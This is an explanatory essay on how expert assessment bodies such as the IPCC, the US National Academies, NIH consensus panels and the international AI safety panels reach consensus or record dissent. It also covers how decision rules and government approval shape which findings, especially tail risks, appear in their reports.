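# Consensus and dissent in expert assessment reports

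## What expert assessment reports are and who has to agree to them

In an expert assessment report, a commissioned group of experts judges the state of knowledge on a question for people who have a decision to make. Governments order these reports on climate change, medicine, radiation, diet and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI), mostly because the research is too extensive and contested for a ministry to digest itself. The US National Academies alone produced 200 to 300 reports a year, according to *Our Study Process*, their public guide from the mid-2010s.

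The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), which compared eight environmental assessments to find out what had made them work, describes assessments as "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts examine what scientists know about a subject and bring it together to answer users' questions. They are deliberative because, as the National Research Council committee explained, panel members work towards a joint judgement to inform someone else's decision, rather than transcribing the literature or deducing a result from it.

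Unlike an assessment report, a research paper presents what scientists themselves measured or observed, and nobody asks them to speak for their field. A systematic review is closer to an assessment. A team searches the literature under a protocol fixed in advance and combines the studies that meet its criteria, so another team using the same protocol should get roughly the same result, whereas two assessment panels given the same studies might reach different conclusions. The *NIH consensus development statement on hydroxyurea treatment for sickle cell disease* (2008) shows how a review and an assessment fit together. The panel received a systematic review, listened to investigators and audience questions over two days of public sessions, and then met in private to decide what to conclude.

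The line between an assessment and a policy recommendation is less firm. Some bodies have rules against making recommendations, while committees of the US National Academies usually make them. A report can include recommendations and still be an assessment.

### Five bodies

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are countries, and scientists write its reports. Each cycle lasts several years and produces three long volumes, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. Each volume has a short summary for policymakers.

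The US National Academies are a private institution with a congressional charter from 1863. Federal agencies pay for most of their studies, and unpaid committees of experts write them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, used a much quicker process from 1977 to 2013, in which a panel heard evidence on a disputed medical question and issued a statement within three days. The National Academies noted that observers thought the format borrowed from the scientific meeting, the court and the town meeting. According to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, the archived notice of its closure, the program produced over 160 statements and ended because many other organisations had begun to review medical evidence.

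There are two expert assessments of AI. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair an International AI Safety Report. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The second assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two bodies does not amount to two independent verdicts.

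### One report from commission to release

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, which is still under way, is a good example because governments have already shown how much effect refusing to agree can have before anyone has disputed a finding.

An assessment begins with terms of reference, which set its questions, schedule and budget. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline, and member governments then decide whether to produce a report and what plan it will follow. The governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), failed for the sixth session in a row to settle both the budget and the publication dates. Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, that the impasse over dates had by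 then lasted nearly three years.

The dispute is as much about politics as workload. Some governments want all three volumes finished in 2028 so that they can inform the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want to spread the work over 2028 and 2029. Delegates in Addis Ababa cut seven options down to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the dates for each. None of the four would have all three volumes out by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. At a virtual session in early December, delegates agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timeline again. The authors, whom the IPCC selected in August 2025, are therefore working without an agreed deadline.

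At the National Academies, too, a sponsor has its main influence at this stage. Staff negotiate a "statement of task" with the sponsor, and a governing committee has to approve it and occasionally turns a study down. After that, the sponsor has no control over how the study proceeds, although under their current principles the National Academies need every sponsor's agreement to make a substantive change to a project. Negotiating the task still gives the sponsor some power over what the report covers, because reviewers check that the committee has not gone beyond its task. A sponsor that doesn't want the report to discuss an extreme outcome therefore has the best chance of avoiding it by leaving it out of the statement of task.

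Governments and observer organisations then nominate IPCC authors, and the bureau of each working group, a small elected committee, chooses among them, considering the range of scientific views, geography and gender. A government can decline to nominate someone, but it cannot by itself remove someone others have nominated. The National Academies screen candidates for conflicts of interest, which they distinguish from opinions; they expect members to have opinions and try to balance them. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public has 20 days to object to a provisional committee. The Academies look into objections and sometimes change the membership as a result.

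Countries could vote against the UN panel but could not veto it. The United Nations received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and the Secretary-General put a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel went ahead, and two of its members are American.

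During drafting, nobody outside the author team has to agree to anything. IPCC lead authors work from the published literature, and at every revision they should "clearly identify disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support". The authors judge whether the support for a view is significant, so a dissenter first has to persuade the rest of the chapter team. Academies committees have the equivalent argument in closed meetings.

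Outside reviewers comment once a draft is written. At the IPCC, experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, whose duties include making sure that the text reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). Reviewers cannot overrule authors at either the IPCC or the National Academies. An Academies committee has to answer its anonymous reviewers but need not agree with them. One or two outside monitors then judge the answers, and an unsatisfied monitor can hold up release. The two institutions differ more in what they let the public see. The IPCC posts the drafts, comments and authors' replies after it accepts a report, so a patient reader can trace an objection that was not adopted. The National Academies keep drafts and comments confidential even after publication.

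Then somebody has to agree to the final text.

| Text | Who has to agree | Can governments or the sponsor change it? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Government delegates, line by line, in consultation with the authors | Yes |
| IPCC chapters | Lead authors; governments then accept the volume as a whole | Rarely, apart from edits to match the summary |
| National Academies report | Every committee member, and the institution's review officials | No |
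| NIH consensus statement | The panel | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, with advice from governments' nominees | No |
| UN AI panel report | The members, by "broad consensus" | No |

How much one member's refusal to agree matters depends on the body's decision rule. The National Academies release a report only after all authors have approved the revised draft, and a member who cannot agree has the right to issue a dissenting opinion, which formally gives each committee member considerable power. Members of the UN panel have less. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel states that it expects no member to endorse every point, so someone who rejects one finding can still sign the whole report. For the International AI Safety Report, the UK government's notice on procedure, *International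 AI Safety Report* (2024), calls for a collaborative effort at consensus and allows the writers to note any remaining dissent.

Governments have the most influence over the IPCC summary, where a delegation can contest a single sentence. Lead authors remain responsible for the underlying scientific chapters, but they may have to alter them to match the summary, even after governments have accepted the volume.

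Requiring official approval can make people doubt a report's independence even if officials change nothing. The US Climate Change Science Program, which coordinated federal climate research in the 2000s, required senior officials to approve each of its assessment products. The National Research Council found that this left stakeholders, especially scientists, wondering whether the people who had set the questions also controlled the answers. Posting the versions from before and after government review only partly eased the suspicion. Doubts can also arise without official approval. UN officials do not review the AI panel's findings, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, still complained that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence.

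By the time a report is published, most chances to refuse agreement have passed. NIH panels released a draft on the third day of the conference and a final version about six weeks later. Between the two, they could correct facts and wording but not findings, according to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*. The National Academies release the finished report to the public and send it to the sponsor, who can ignore it if they dislike it.

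### Tails, uncertainty and disagreement

In 1979 a National Research Council panel estimated that the planet would warm by 1.5 to 4.5°C if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Somebody planning for bad cases needs to know how likely the values near the top of that range are, and the values above it. A probability distribution gives that information. It divides 100% of the probability among all the possible values, usually with most of it around a central region and a little towards the extremes. The far end, where there is little probability, is called the tail, and a tail risk is an outcome in the tail that would do great harm.

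Unlikely extreme outcomes can matter far more than their probability suggests. Suppose the ordinary outcome has a 95% chance and causes a loss of 1 unit, while the extreme outcome has a 5% chance and causes a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 units, and 84% of it comes from the extreme outcome. Now suppose the panel lowers the 5% to 2.5%, perhaps because a few members find the higher figure alarmist. The expected loss falls by about two-fifths, to about 3.5 units, although the panel has barely changed its account of what will probably happen.

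One expert's distribution expresses that expert's uncertainty, while disagreement is the gap between different experts' distributions. Reporting only an average can hide the difference. If two panels of ten people estimate the chance that warming from doubled carbon dioxide exceeds 4.5°C, all ten on the first panel might answer 10%, while on the second nine answer 1% and the tenth answers 91%. Both panels average 10%. Better measurements would probably help everyone on the first panel, since they are all unsure in the same way. The second panel, whose members are nearly certain of opposite answers, needs to find out what the tenth person has seen or assumed that the others have not.

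The IPCC asks its authors to use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of likelihood or confidence, and to base it mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. A low-confidence phrase may therefore reflect thin evidence or disagreement among well-informed people, and readers cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

### Why sponsors want one voice

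A sponsor pays for an assessment to act on it or to justify not acting, and one text backed by a whole panel serves either purpose better than ten separate opinions. It also makes it harder for an opponent to pick a convenient expert. An agreed text gives governments that have to bargain with each other common ground. Varadhan pointed out that the IPCC deadlock could leave countries to plan the next phase of climate action without consensus on questions such as how far some of the warming might be reversible. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility.

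Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard and co-author of *Discerning Experts*, a 2019 study of how assessments work, told Living Lab Radio that the expectation of consensus picked up only after the Second World War, because scientists had begun to fear that speaking with several voices would make them look ignorant or help people who wanted to exploit their differences. The fear of exploitation had some basis. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and Erik Conway, documents how a few politically connected scientists misled the public by playing up disagreements about climate change and other subjects.

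When a panel speaks with one voice, readers lose information about how much its members' estimates differ. A minister who reads "about 10%" cannot tell which of the two imaginary panels wrote it. If the members instead look for a range that everyone can sign, the estimates that only one or two of them hold are the easiest to drop, and some of those may concern extreme outcomes. Sponsors may also lose trust if a disagreement that the panel left out of its report surfaces later. Oreskes thinks scientists should risk being candid, because she believes people trust experts more when the experts are open about what they do not know. A sponsor could doubt this claim about public opinion and still want the report to record the disagreement. For example, an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall would benefit from knowing that one competent specialist in ten expects the sea to rise two metres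 while the others expect half a metre.

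## What counts as consensus, and what each decision rule lets through

People use "consensus" both for agreement among scientists who may never have met and for a text that all members of a panel have signed, even if they don't agree. Readers therefore can't infer much from the word alone about what the experts believe.

### Four meanings of consensus

When many researchers reach the same view separately, an outsider can find their consensus by counting. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén cites a 2013 survey by John Cook and colleagues. Of the climate science abstracts that took a position on whether humans are contributing to global warming, 97.1% endorsed the idea. The researchers counted this way don't have to compromise, because they don't have to write a joint statement. But the person counting decides which views are the same. Historians credit several physicists, including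 Joule and Helmholtz, with separately discovering the conservation of energy. Pham (2020), in *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, repeats Thomas Kuhn's suspicion that historians found this agreement by stating the principle abstractly enough to cover everyone.

Members of a panel divide the work, argue, and settle on a joint position, which Pham calls collaborative consensus. In a large assessment, no member knows enough to check the whole text, so everyone accepts some claims on a colleague's authority. Pham thinks critics and defenders of the IPCC are both wrong to count how many experts agree, because people should judge a joint position by how well the group worked together. That seems right about the IPCC's text, but the number of experts who agree is still useful evidence about the climate.

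Members can also settle on a position they don't believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes a group as jointly accepting a claim when its members have openly shown that they will let it stand as the group's view, provided the others do too. They should then defend it when they speak for the group, whatever they think privately. In the 1950s, a group of American geneticists recommended a maximum radiation dose of 10 roentgens even though, according to Pham, they disagreed deeply about how to calculate a limit and doubted that anyone could do so accurately.

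Silence is the weakest form of agreement. A chair says "I take it we all agree", nobody speaks, and the group has decided. Philippe Urfalino argues in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* (2014) that much "decision by consensus" works this way in practice, and that it suits groups who want to decide without dividing. Beatty, in *Consensus* (2018), says the IPCC also decides this way, and objects that the procedure doesn't show how far individual members agree. Silence in the official record can also indicate consensus. In its minutes of a February 2025 meeting, the European Medicines Agency recorded that a committee had agreed all its decisions "by consensus, unless otherwise specified".

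Participants can misjudge how they reached a decision. Pritzlaff-Scheele (2017), in *Between "Apparent Unanimity" and Majority Vote*, filmed 50 small groups making decisions. In an experiment that asked groups of five to decide unanimously, some groups settled part of the question by majority vote and still regarded the whole result as unanimous.

### Rules for closing a discussion

Under a unanimity rule, every member has to approve the text. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting some claim. If they judge independently, all 100 accept it only about 0.6% of the time, while more than 90 accept it about 97% of the time. A large body that requires unanimity will therefore fail to endorse many claims that nearly all its members believe.

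A rule of no sustained objection lets a text through unless somebody objects openly and keeps objecting. This formally gives every member a veto, but Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, argues that the veto is mostly illusory. Many groups fall back on a majority vote if consensus fails, so a lone objector knows that the others can win anyway. Where members have to go on working together, being difficult also loses them goodwill, and some can bear that loss more easily than others. The chair also has a good deal of discretion in deciding whether mumbling and frowning amount to an objection. Krick quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote that support for the chosen option may vary "from enthusiasm to abstaining from obstruction".

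Majority and supermajority rules require a fixed share of the votes, such as more than half or four-fifths. They make the level of support visible, at least to the people in the room, but they can lead a group to contradict itself. Pham uses an example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. One judge thinks the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. Another agrees that the contract forbade it but thinks the defendant didn't do it. The third thinks the defendant did it but the contract allowed it. A majority therefore accepts each premise, yet a majority also finds the defendant not liable. A three-member risk panel could even accept every step of a three-step argument for a danger by majority vote while no member accepts the conclusion, if each member doubts a different step.

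A chair can also decide alone, or with a few writers, after hearing everyone. The International AI Safety Report is close to this, since its chair and writers have final say over the text. This rule is fast and can preserve an awkward finding that a committee would have toned down or removed, but the result depends heavily on who the chair is.

### How two American institutions reached agreement

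National Academies committees usually have 10 to 20 members and work for six months to two years. Individual members often draft sections, but the whole committee is the author of record and shares responsibility for every sentence. Under the Academies' current rules, a draft goes to outside reviewers only when all the authors have said they are satisfied with its form and content. The report also needs approval before release, so each member has two formal chances to withhold agreement.

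Most committees end up unanimous, according to the National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a collection of guides. Its 2005 booklet for new committee members tells them to seek consensus, but "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". It adds that explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than issuing unanimous conclusions too limited to help anyone understand the issue. It also asks committees that assess risks to distinguish conclusions based on evidence from those based on judgement. This is good advice, but the sign-off rule doesn't enforce it, because a weak conclusion needs the same signatures as a strong one and gets them more easily.

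For its consensus conferences, NIH excluded from the panel anyone who had published on the topic or taken a public position on it, rather than balancing members' opinions. The 12 to 16 panellists had about six weeks to read the systematic review before the conference. Public sessions filled the first day and a half, with around 21 speakers, most of them specialists who might have strong views. The panellists wrote a draft on the second afternoon and evening. The next morning they read it out, took comments, withdrew to revise it, and then met reporters.

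NIH's description of the process sets out this timetable but no voting rule. The timetable may have largely determined which objections changed the wording, since a panellist with a lone objection had one evening to win over the others. Choosing panellists with no stake in the dispute probably also made agreement easier, but it meant that the specialists who best understood the dispute were absent when the panel settled the wording.

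### Five members and one number

Suppose the five members of a panel put the chance of some harm at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Each member will support publishing "the chance is at least x" if their own estimate is x or higher, and "the chance is at most x" if it is x or lower.

| Rule | Highest "at least" claim that passes | Lowest "at most" claim that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1% | 40% |
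| Four of five | 5% | 20% |
| Majority | 10% | 10% |
| No sustained objection | Depends on who keeps objecting | Depends on who keeps objecting |
| Decision by a chair | Whatever the chair chooses | Whatever the chair chooses |

Under unanimity, the member whose estimate is 1% blocks anything stronger than "at least 1%". Someone who reads only that statement will probably plan for a chance of around 1%, although four of the five members think it is at least 5%. Under a rule of no sustained objection, "at least 5%" passes if the most optimistic member drops their objection, and "at least 10%" passes if the next most optimistic member also drops theirs.

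Unanimity does not necessarily make panels understate danger, because it treats both ends of the range the same way. The member at 40% can block any "at most" claim lower than 40%. If the panel prints "between 1% and 40%", everyone can sign and the range includes every estimate. Information about the extremes is lost when the panel prints only one bound or a central figure. A reader who saw only the median of 10% or the average of 15.2% would not know that one member in five thinks the harm is nearly as likely as not.

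Which bound the panel reports depends largely on the question. A sponsor who asks what the panel can say with confidence about the danger will tend to get the lower bound, while one who asks how bad a risk the panel can rule out will get the upper bound. Relaxing the rule to a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. It raises the lower bound from 1% to 10%, but it also reduces the upper bound to 10%, so the estimate of 40% no longer appears.

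Real panels can hide disagreement in ways this example leaves out. A range of 1% to 40% looks embarrassing in a summary, so colleagues may press the members with the lowest and highest estimates to change them, and the result won't show if a member did so just to be agreeable. Panels can also avoid numbers. All five members could sign a statement that the chance is "significant" while each means something different by it.

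### Unanimity and majority in juries

Researchers have studied the effects of decision rules most closely in juries. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 mock juries of twelve people the same filmed murder trial. They told some juries to reach a unanimous verdict and allowed others to stop at ten votes or at eight. The juries' discussions differed more than their verdicts did. Juries that needed unanimity deliberated longer and went through the evidence more thoroughly. The others tended to vote early and finish soon after they had enough votes, and members of small minorities spoke less.

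Requiring unanimity can improve discussion, because people have to answer a dissenter whose vote they need. But unlike a jury, which chooses from a short list of verdicts, a panel can reword its findings until everyone accepts them. The rule may therefore improve a panel's discussion but still lead it to publish a weaker claim.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reached a less favourable conclusion in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a mathematical model of jury voting. Each juror privately sees a piece of evidence that points the right way with some probability, say 80%. The jurors all want the correct verdict, but they vote without talking to one another. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other eleven have all voted to convict. A juror whose own evidence suggests innocence can reason that, if their vote matters, the other eleven probably had reasons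 to vote guilty, so it can make sense to vote guilty too.

When jurors reason like this, their votes carry less information about the evidence they saw. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely to begin with, and jurors consider convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror could do better by voting differently, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts about 14% of innocent defendants and acquits about 37% of guilty ones. If seven votes are enough to convict, jurors can vote according to their evidence, and the two error rates fall to about 0.4% and 2%. As the jury grows, both error rates approach zero under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

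If a panel needs every signature for an alarming finding, the model predicts that members will sign findings they privately doubt, because they assume the others know something. People who worry about consensus usually fear the reverse, that members will hold out until the finding is weak. But the model assumes that jurors don't talk to each other. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that if jurors can hold a straw poll first and want roughly the same things, they have good reason to reveal what they know, and unanimity then performs well. Panel members talk for months, but they may not want the same things, since one may most fear causing a false alarm and another missing a catastrophe. The jury models are therefore a weak guide to which rule a panel should choose.

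### When agreement is evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, gives the optimistic case for trusting a group. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right 68% of the time. With 101 such people, this rises to about 98%. The improvement depends on independence. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example, a hundred people who all copy a guru are no more likely to be right than the guru alone. Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is unclear which real cases meet the theorem's conditions, or how anyone would tell.

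Miller's own approach is to ask what best explains an agreement. The experts may know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, share a bias, or want to present a united front for some other reason. Miller thinks that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree:

- The experts mean the same things by their terms and use the same standards of evidence. The agreement that governments reached at the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo arguably fails here, because the text left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings.
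- Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against the conclusion.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

Stomach ulcers show how a large and respectable consensus can fail. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible, and that theory's supporters had much lower standing. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also earned more from treating ulcers as a chronic illness than they would have from curing them with a single course of antibiotics. These pressures were independent but all favored the acid theory, so having a mixed group of people did not protect against the error. In 1984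 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize. The consensus fails Miller's second condition because doctors had evidence for the bacterial theory and did not take it seriously.

Philosophers disagree about whether the diversity condition is necessary. Miller imagines a series of good studies, using different methods, which all find that passive smoking is harmless. Anyone would reconsider that finding after learning that tobacco companies had funded all of them. Jacob Stegenga replies that more rigorous methods of weighing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can make it harder to hold people to a common standard. Stegenga may be right about what experts should do among themselves, but a minister who can't evaluate the studies can still find out who funded them.

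Miriam Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, accepts that agreement among experts can be additional evidence but warns against treating it as certainty. Her conditions are much stricter than Miller's. As Pham explains, Solomon thinks the disappearance of dissent is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes, as plate tectonics did once it could explain everything its rivals explained and more. That seldom happens, so she expects justified consensus to be rare. She also doubts that the NIH conferences added much knowledge, because a consensus statement was premature when the evidence was thin and unnecessary when it was already clear. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel answer that such panels deal with questions between science and policy that ordinary research doesn't address. This is a good defence of holding the conferences, since governments often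 have to act before the evidence is clear, but it doesn't show that a panel's agreement makes its answer more likely to be true.

Dellsén argues that, where experts could plausibly be mistaken, a little dissent often gives outsiders more reason to believe a theory than unanimity would. In Miller's imaginary group of 100, independent judges are almost never unanimous. If a real field of that size is unanimous, the likelier explanation may be that most of its members followed the majority. Some dissent suggests that members were thinking for themselves. Dellsén's argument is about opinion across a field, and it applies less to a panel's report, because when an institution asks every author to approve the text, unanimous approval may reflect only the rule.

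In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore propose that a group should aim to agree on whether it has deliberated adequately, rather than on the conclusion itself. They think good deliberation needs people who are committed to a dissenting view. The conclusion can then stand as the group's position even though some members reject it. On the panel of five, the member who put the chance at 40% could confirm that the others had listened properly to the case for a high estimate, without signing a sentence that puts it at 10%.

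## Line-by-line approval of summaries by governments

At the IPCC, governments as well as authors must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Many more people read this summary than the full report.

The IPCC's procedures distinguish three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary after discussing it line by line. They "adopt", section by section, the longer part of a synthesis report, which combines the findings of the three volumes. They "accept" a full volume without debating its text, which means only that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. Authors must list in writing any edits they later make to the volume to match the summary, according to a fact sheet from the IPCC (2024).

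Line-by-line approval of a whole volume would be unworkable. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, brought a 40-page summary to an approval session for the first assessment. Delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. The 40 pages became a "technical summary", which governments accept without line-by-line approval, and a shorter text became the summary for policymakers.

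### Who is in the room

A small team, usually with two authors from each chapter, drafts the summary and revises it after governments send written comments. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the authors learn from these comments which statements will cross a government's red lines. They may then keep a statement and defend it, or they may censor themselves, which no record of the approval session will show.

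The session usually lasts about a week, or two weeks online. The working group's co-chairs sit on a podium with support staff and the authors whose section is under discussion. Delegations sit in alphabetical order by country, with observer organisations and the other authors behind them. A screen shows everyone the text, with the current passage highlighted in yellow.

Countries take part unequally. On average, 111 governments have sent delegates to approve a synthesis report. But Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that have attended at least one of these sessions typically sent one person, who can't attend simultaneous side meetings or easily last through the all-night sittings at the end. Hughes also found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions recorded in conference reporters' summaries of the 2021 and 2022 sessions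 for the three volumes of the sixth assessment. About 30 governments do most of the negotiating, and the others mostly agree by staying silent.

### The path of a sentence

The chair opens discussion of a passage, and its authors explain the evidence for it. Delegates ask questions or propose new wording, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the underlying volume. If nobody else asks to speak, the passage is agreed.

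If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them into a "huddle", an informal conversation with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Finding a wording can take minutes or days. The wording then returns to the full session, where any delegation can object again. At the 1995 session on physical science, the Saudi delegation missed a side meeting and then objected to the resulting text. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. Mohammad Al-Sabban, who headed the delegation, answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

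In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the IPCC's finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. One of their suggestions was to delete "very", which would have lowered the stated probability from at least 90% to at least 66% in the IPCC's calibrated language. The published sentence kept "very likely".

Authors can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts the volume it summarizes. De Pryck thinks governments could not generally override them without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. But omitting a finding doesn't contradict the volume, so authors have much weaker grounds for resisting a deletion. They can still threaten to resign, as some did when governments came close to deleting their paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis summary. John Broome, a philosopher and one of those authors, recalled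 that the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

### When consensus fails

Since shortly after its first assessment, the IPCC has had a written rule for when governments cannot reach consensus. They must first use "all best endeavours" to agree. If they judge that they cannot agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded" (reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA 2016). If they cannot agree on a procedural decision, they follow the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies.

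Formally, no government can veto a summary. It can have its objection recorded while the others go ahead. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, describes this option as "rarely utilised" for summaries but gives no count. Delegates may avoid it partly because they dislike being named in such a prominent document. According to De Pryck, they generally ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead, where few readers will find them.

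The threat of being named in a footnote can still persuade a government to drop its objection. In the 1995 dispute with Santer, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named. But the threat only works against an isolated government. When many delegations remain unsatisfied, the sentence or figure is normally removed, as De Pryck's flowchart of the process shows.

The IPCC (2024) protects scientific dissent more firmly in the long volumes than in the summaries. In the long volumes, lead authors must record valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, even if no one asks them to.

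### What approval changes

*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) is an ethnographic study of the approval of the 2014 synthesis summary, at a session in Copenhagen with about 450 participants. De Pryck concluded that consensus applied to the document as a whole and not to its individual statements. Authors and governments had reached that consensus through compromises at different stages, as each tried to get their own perspective into the text. Approval of the summary therefore doesn't show that every government would have endorsed a given sentence on its own.

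The best counts come from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. They also looked at particular passages from the fifth assessment that were politically sensitive:

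| Passage (summary) | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (physical science) | 132 | 217 |
| Cumulative emissions (physical science) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (impacts) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (impacts) | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation (mitigation) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (synthesis) | 156 | 0 |

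The text on controversial findings often got longer, probably because delegates asked for explanations and qualifications. The passage on cumulative emissions concerned the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's work, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The people who wrote the passage had expected resistance and prepared for it.

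The mitigation summary fared worse in 2014. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the most divisive question was how to group countries, since the grouping could affect who had to cut emissions. Some developed countries preferred grouping by income, while some fast-growing developing countries wanted to keep the older division between developed and developing. A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Mach and colleagues counted three figures and ten figure panels lost, all showing emissions by region or income group. Hughes, relying on a conference report, says four figures and all the related paragraphs were lost. The full volume still covered the subject, and some of its authors then published the deleted figures in *Science*.

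Mach and colleagues classified every change to the 2014 impacts summary by its purpose. Authors made 598 of the 886 changes before the session opened, and the other 288 were made during it. Changes made in the session were most often meant to add examples or make the text more relevant to policy. Only about 6% of the purposes assigned to these changes concerned how heavily to qualify a statement. This is some evidence against the idea that delegates spend the week adding caveats, but it comes from one summary, and one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary.

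The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted it to be harder to use. Reporters recorded seven attempts by Saudi Arabia to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a statement to uncaptured emissions, which leaves room for fossil fuels with carbon capture. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia succeeded in giving carbon capture more prominence in the 2022 report.

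### Dilution and commitment

Critics say that approval makes findings too vague to offend anyone. The 2014 deletions support this criticism, as does the 2007 session on impacts, where a lead author reportedly walked out after delegates lowered the stated certainty of a finding in response to Chinese and Saudi objections. Accounts of what happened differ.

The best-documented deletions in these cases concerned who was responsible for emissions and how well international agreements had worked. The best-known complaint about a missing extreme, over sea-level rise in the 2007 report, was about how the scientists had written their chapter. These cases therefore don't show that governments routinely remove extreme outcomes. Government approval may be a bigger threat to findings that assign responsibility than to findings about tail risks, at least when the risk doesn't implicate a particular country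 or industry.

Defenders reply that approval commits governments to the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had all approved it. Delegates generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved finding in the UN climate negotiations. De Pryck notes that campaigners have also begun to use the summaries as evidence in court.

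This commitment can be weak. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the meeting's report state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a proposal that the UN climate conference "welcome" the report. A delegation's approval also does little to inform politicians at home. British delegates have long been among the most active in approving the summaries, yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* indicates that members of the UK parliament underestimate how soon global emissions need to peak.

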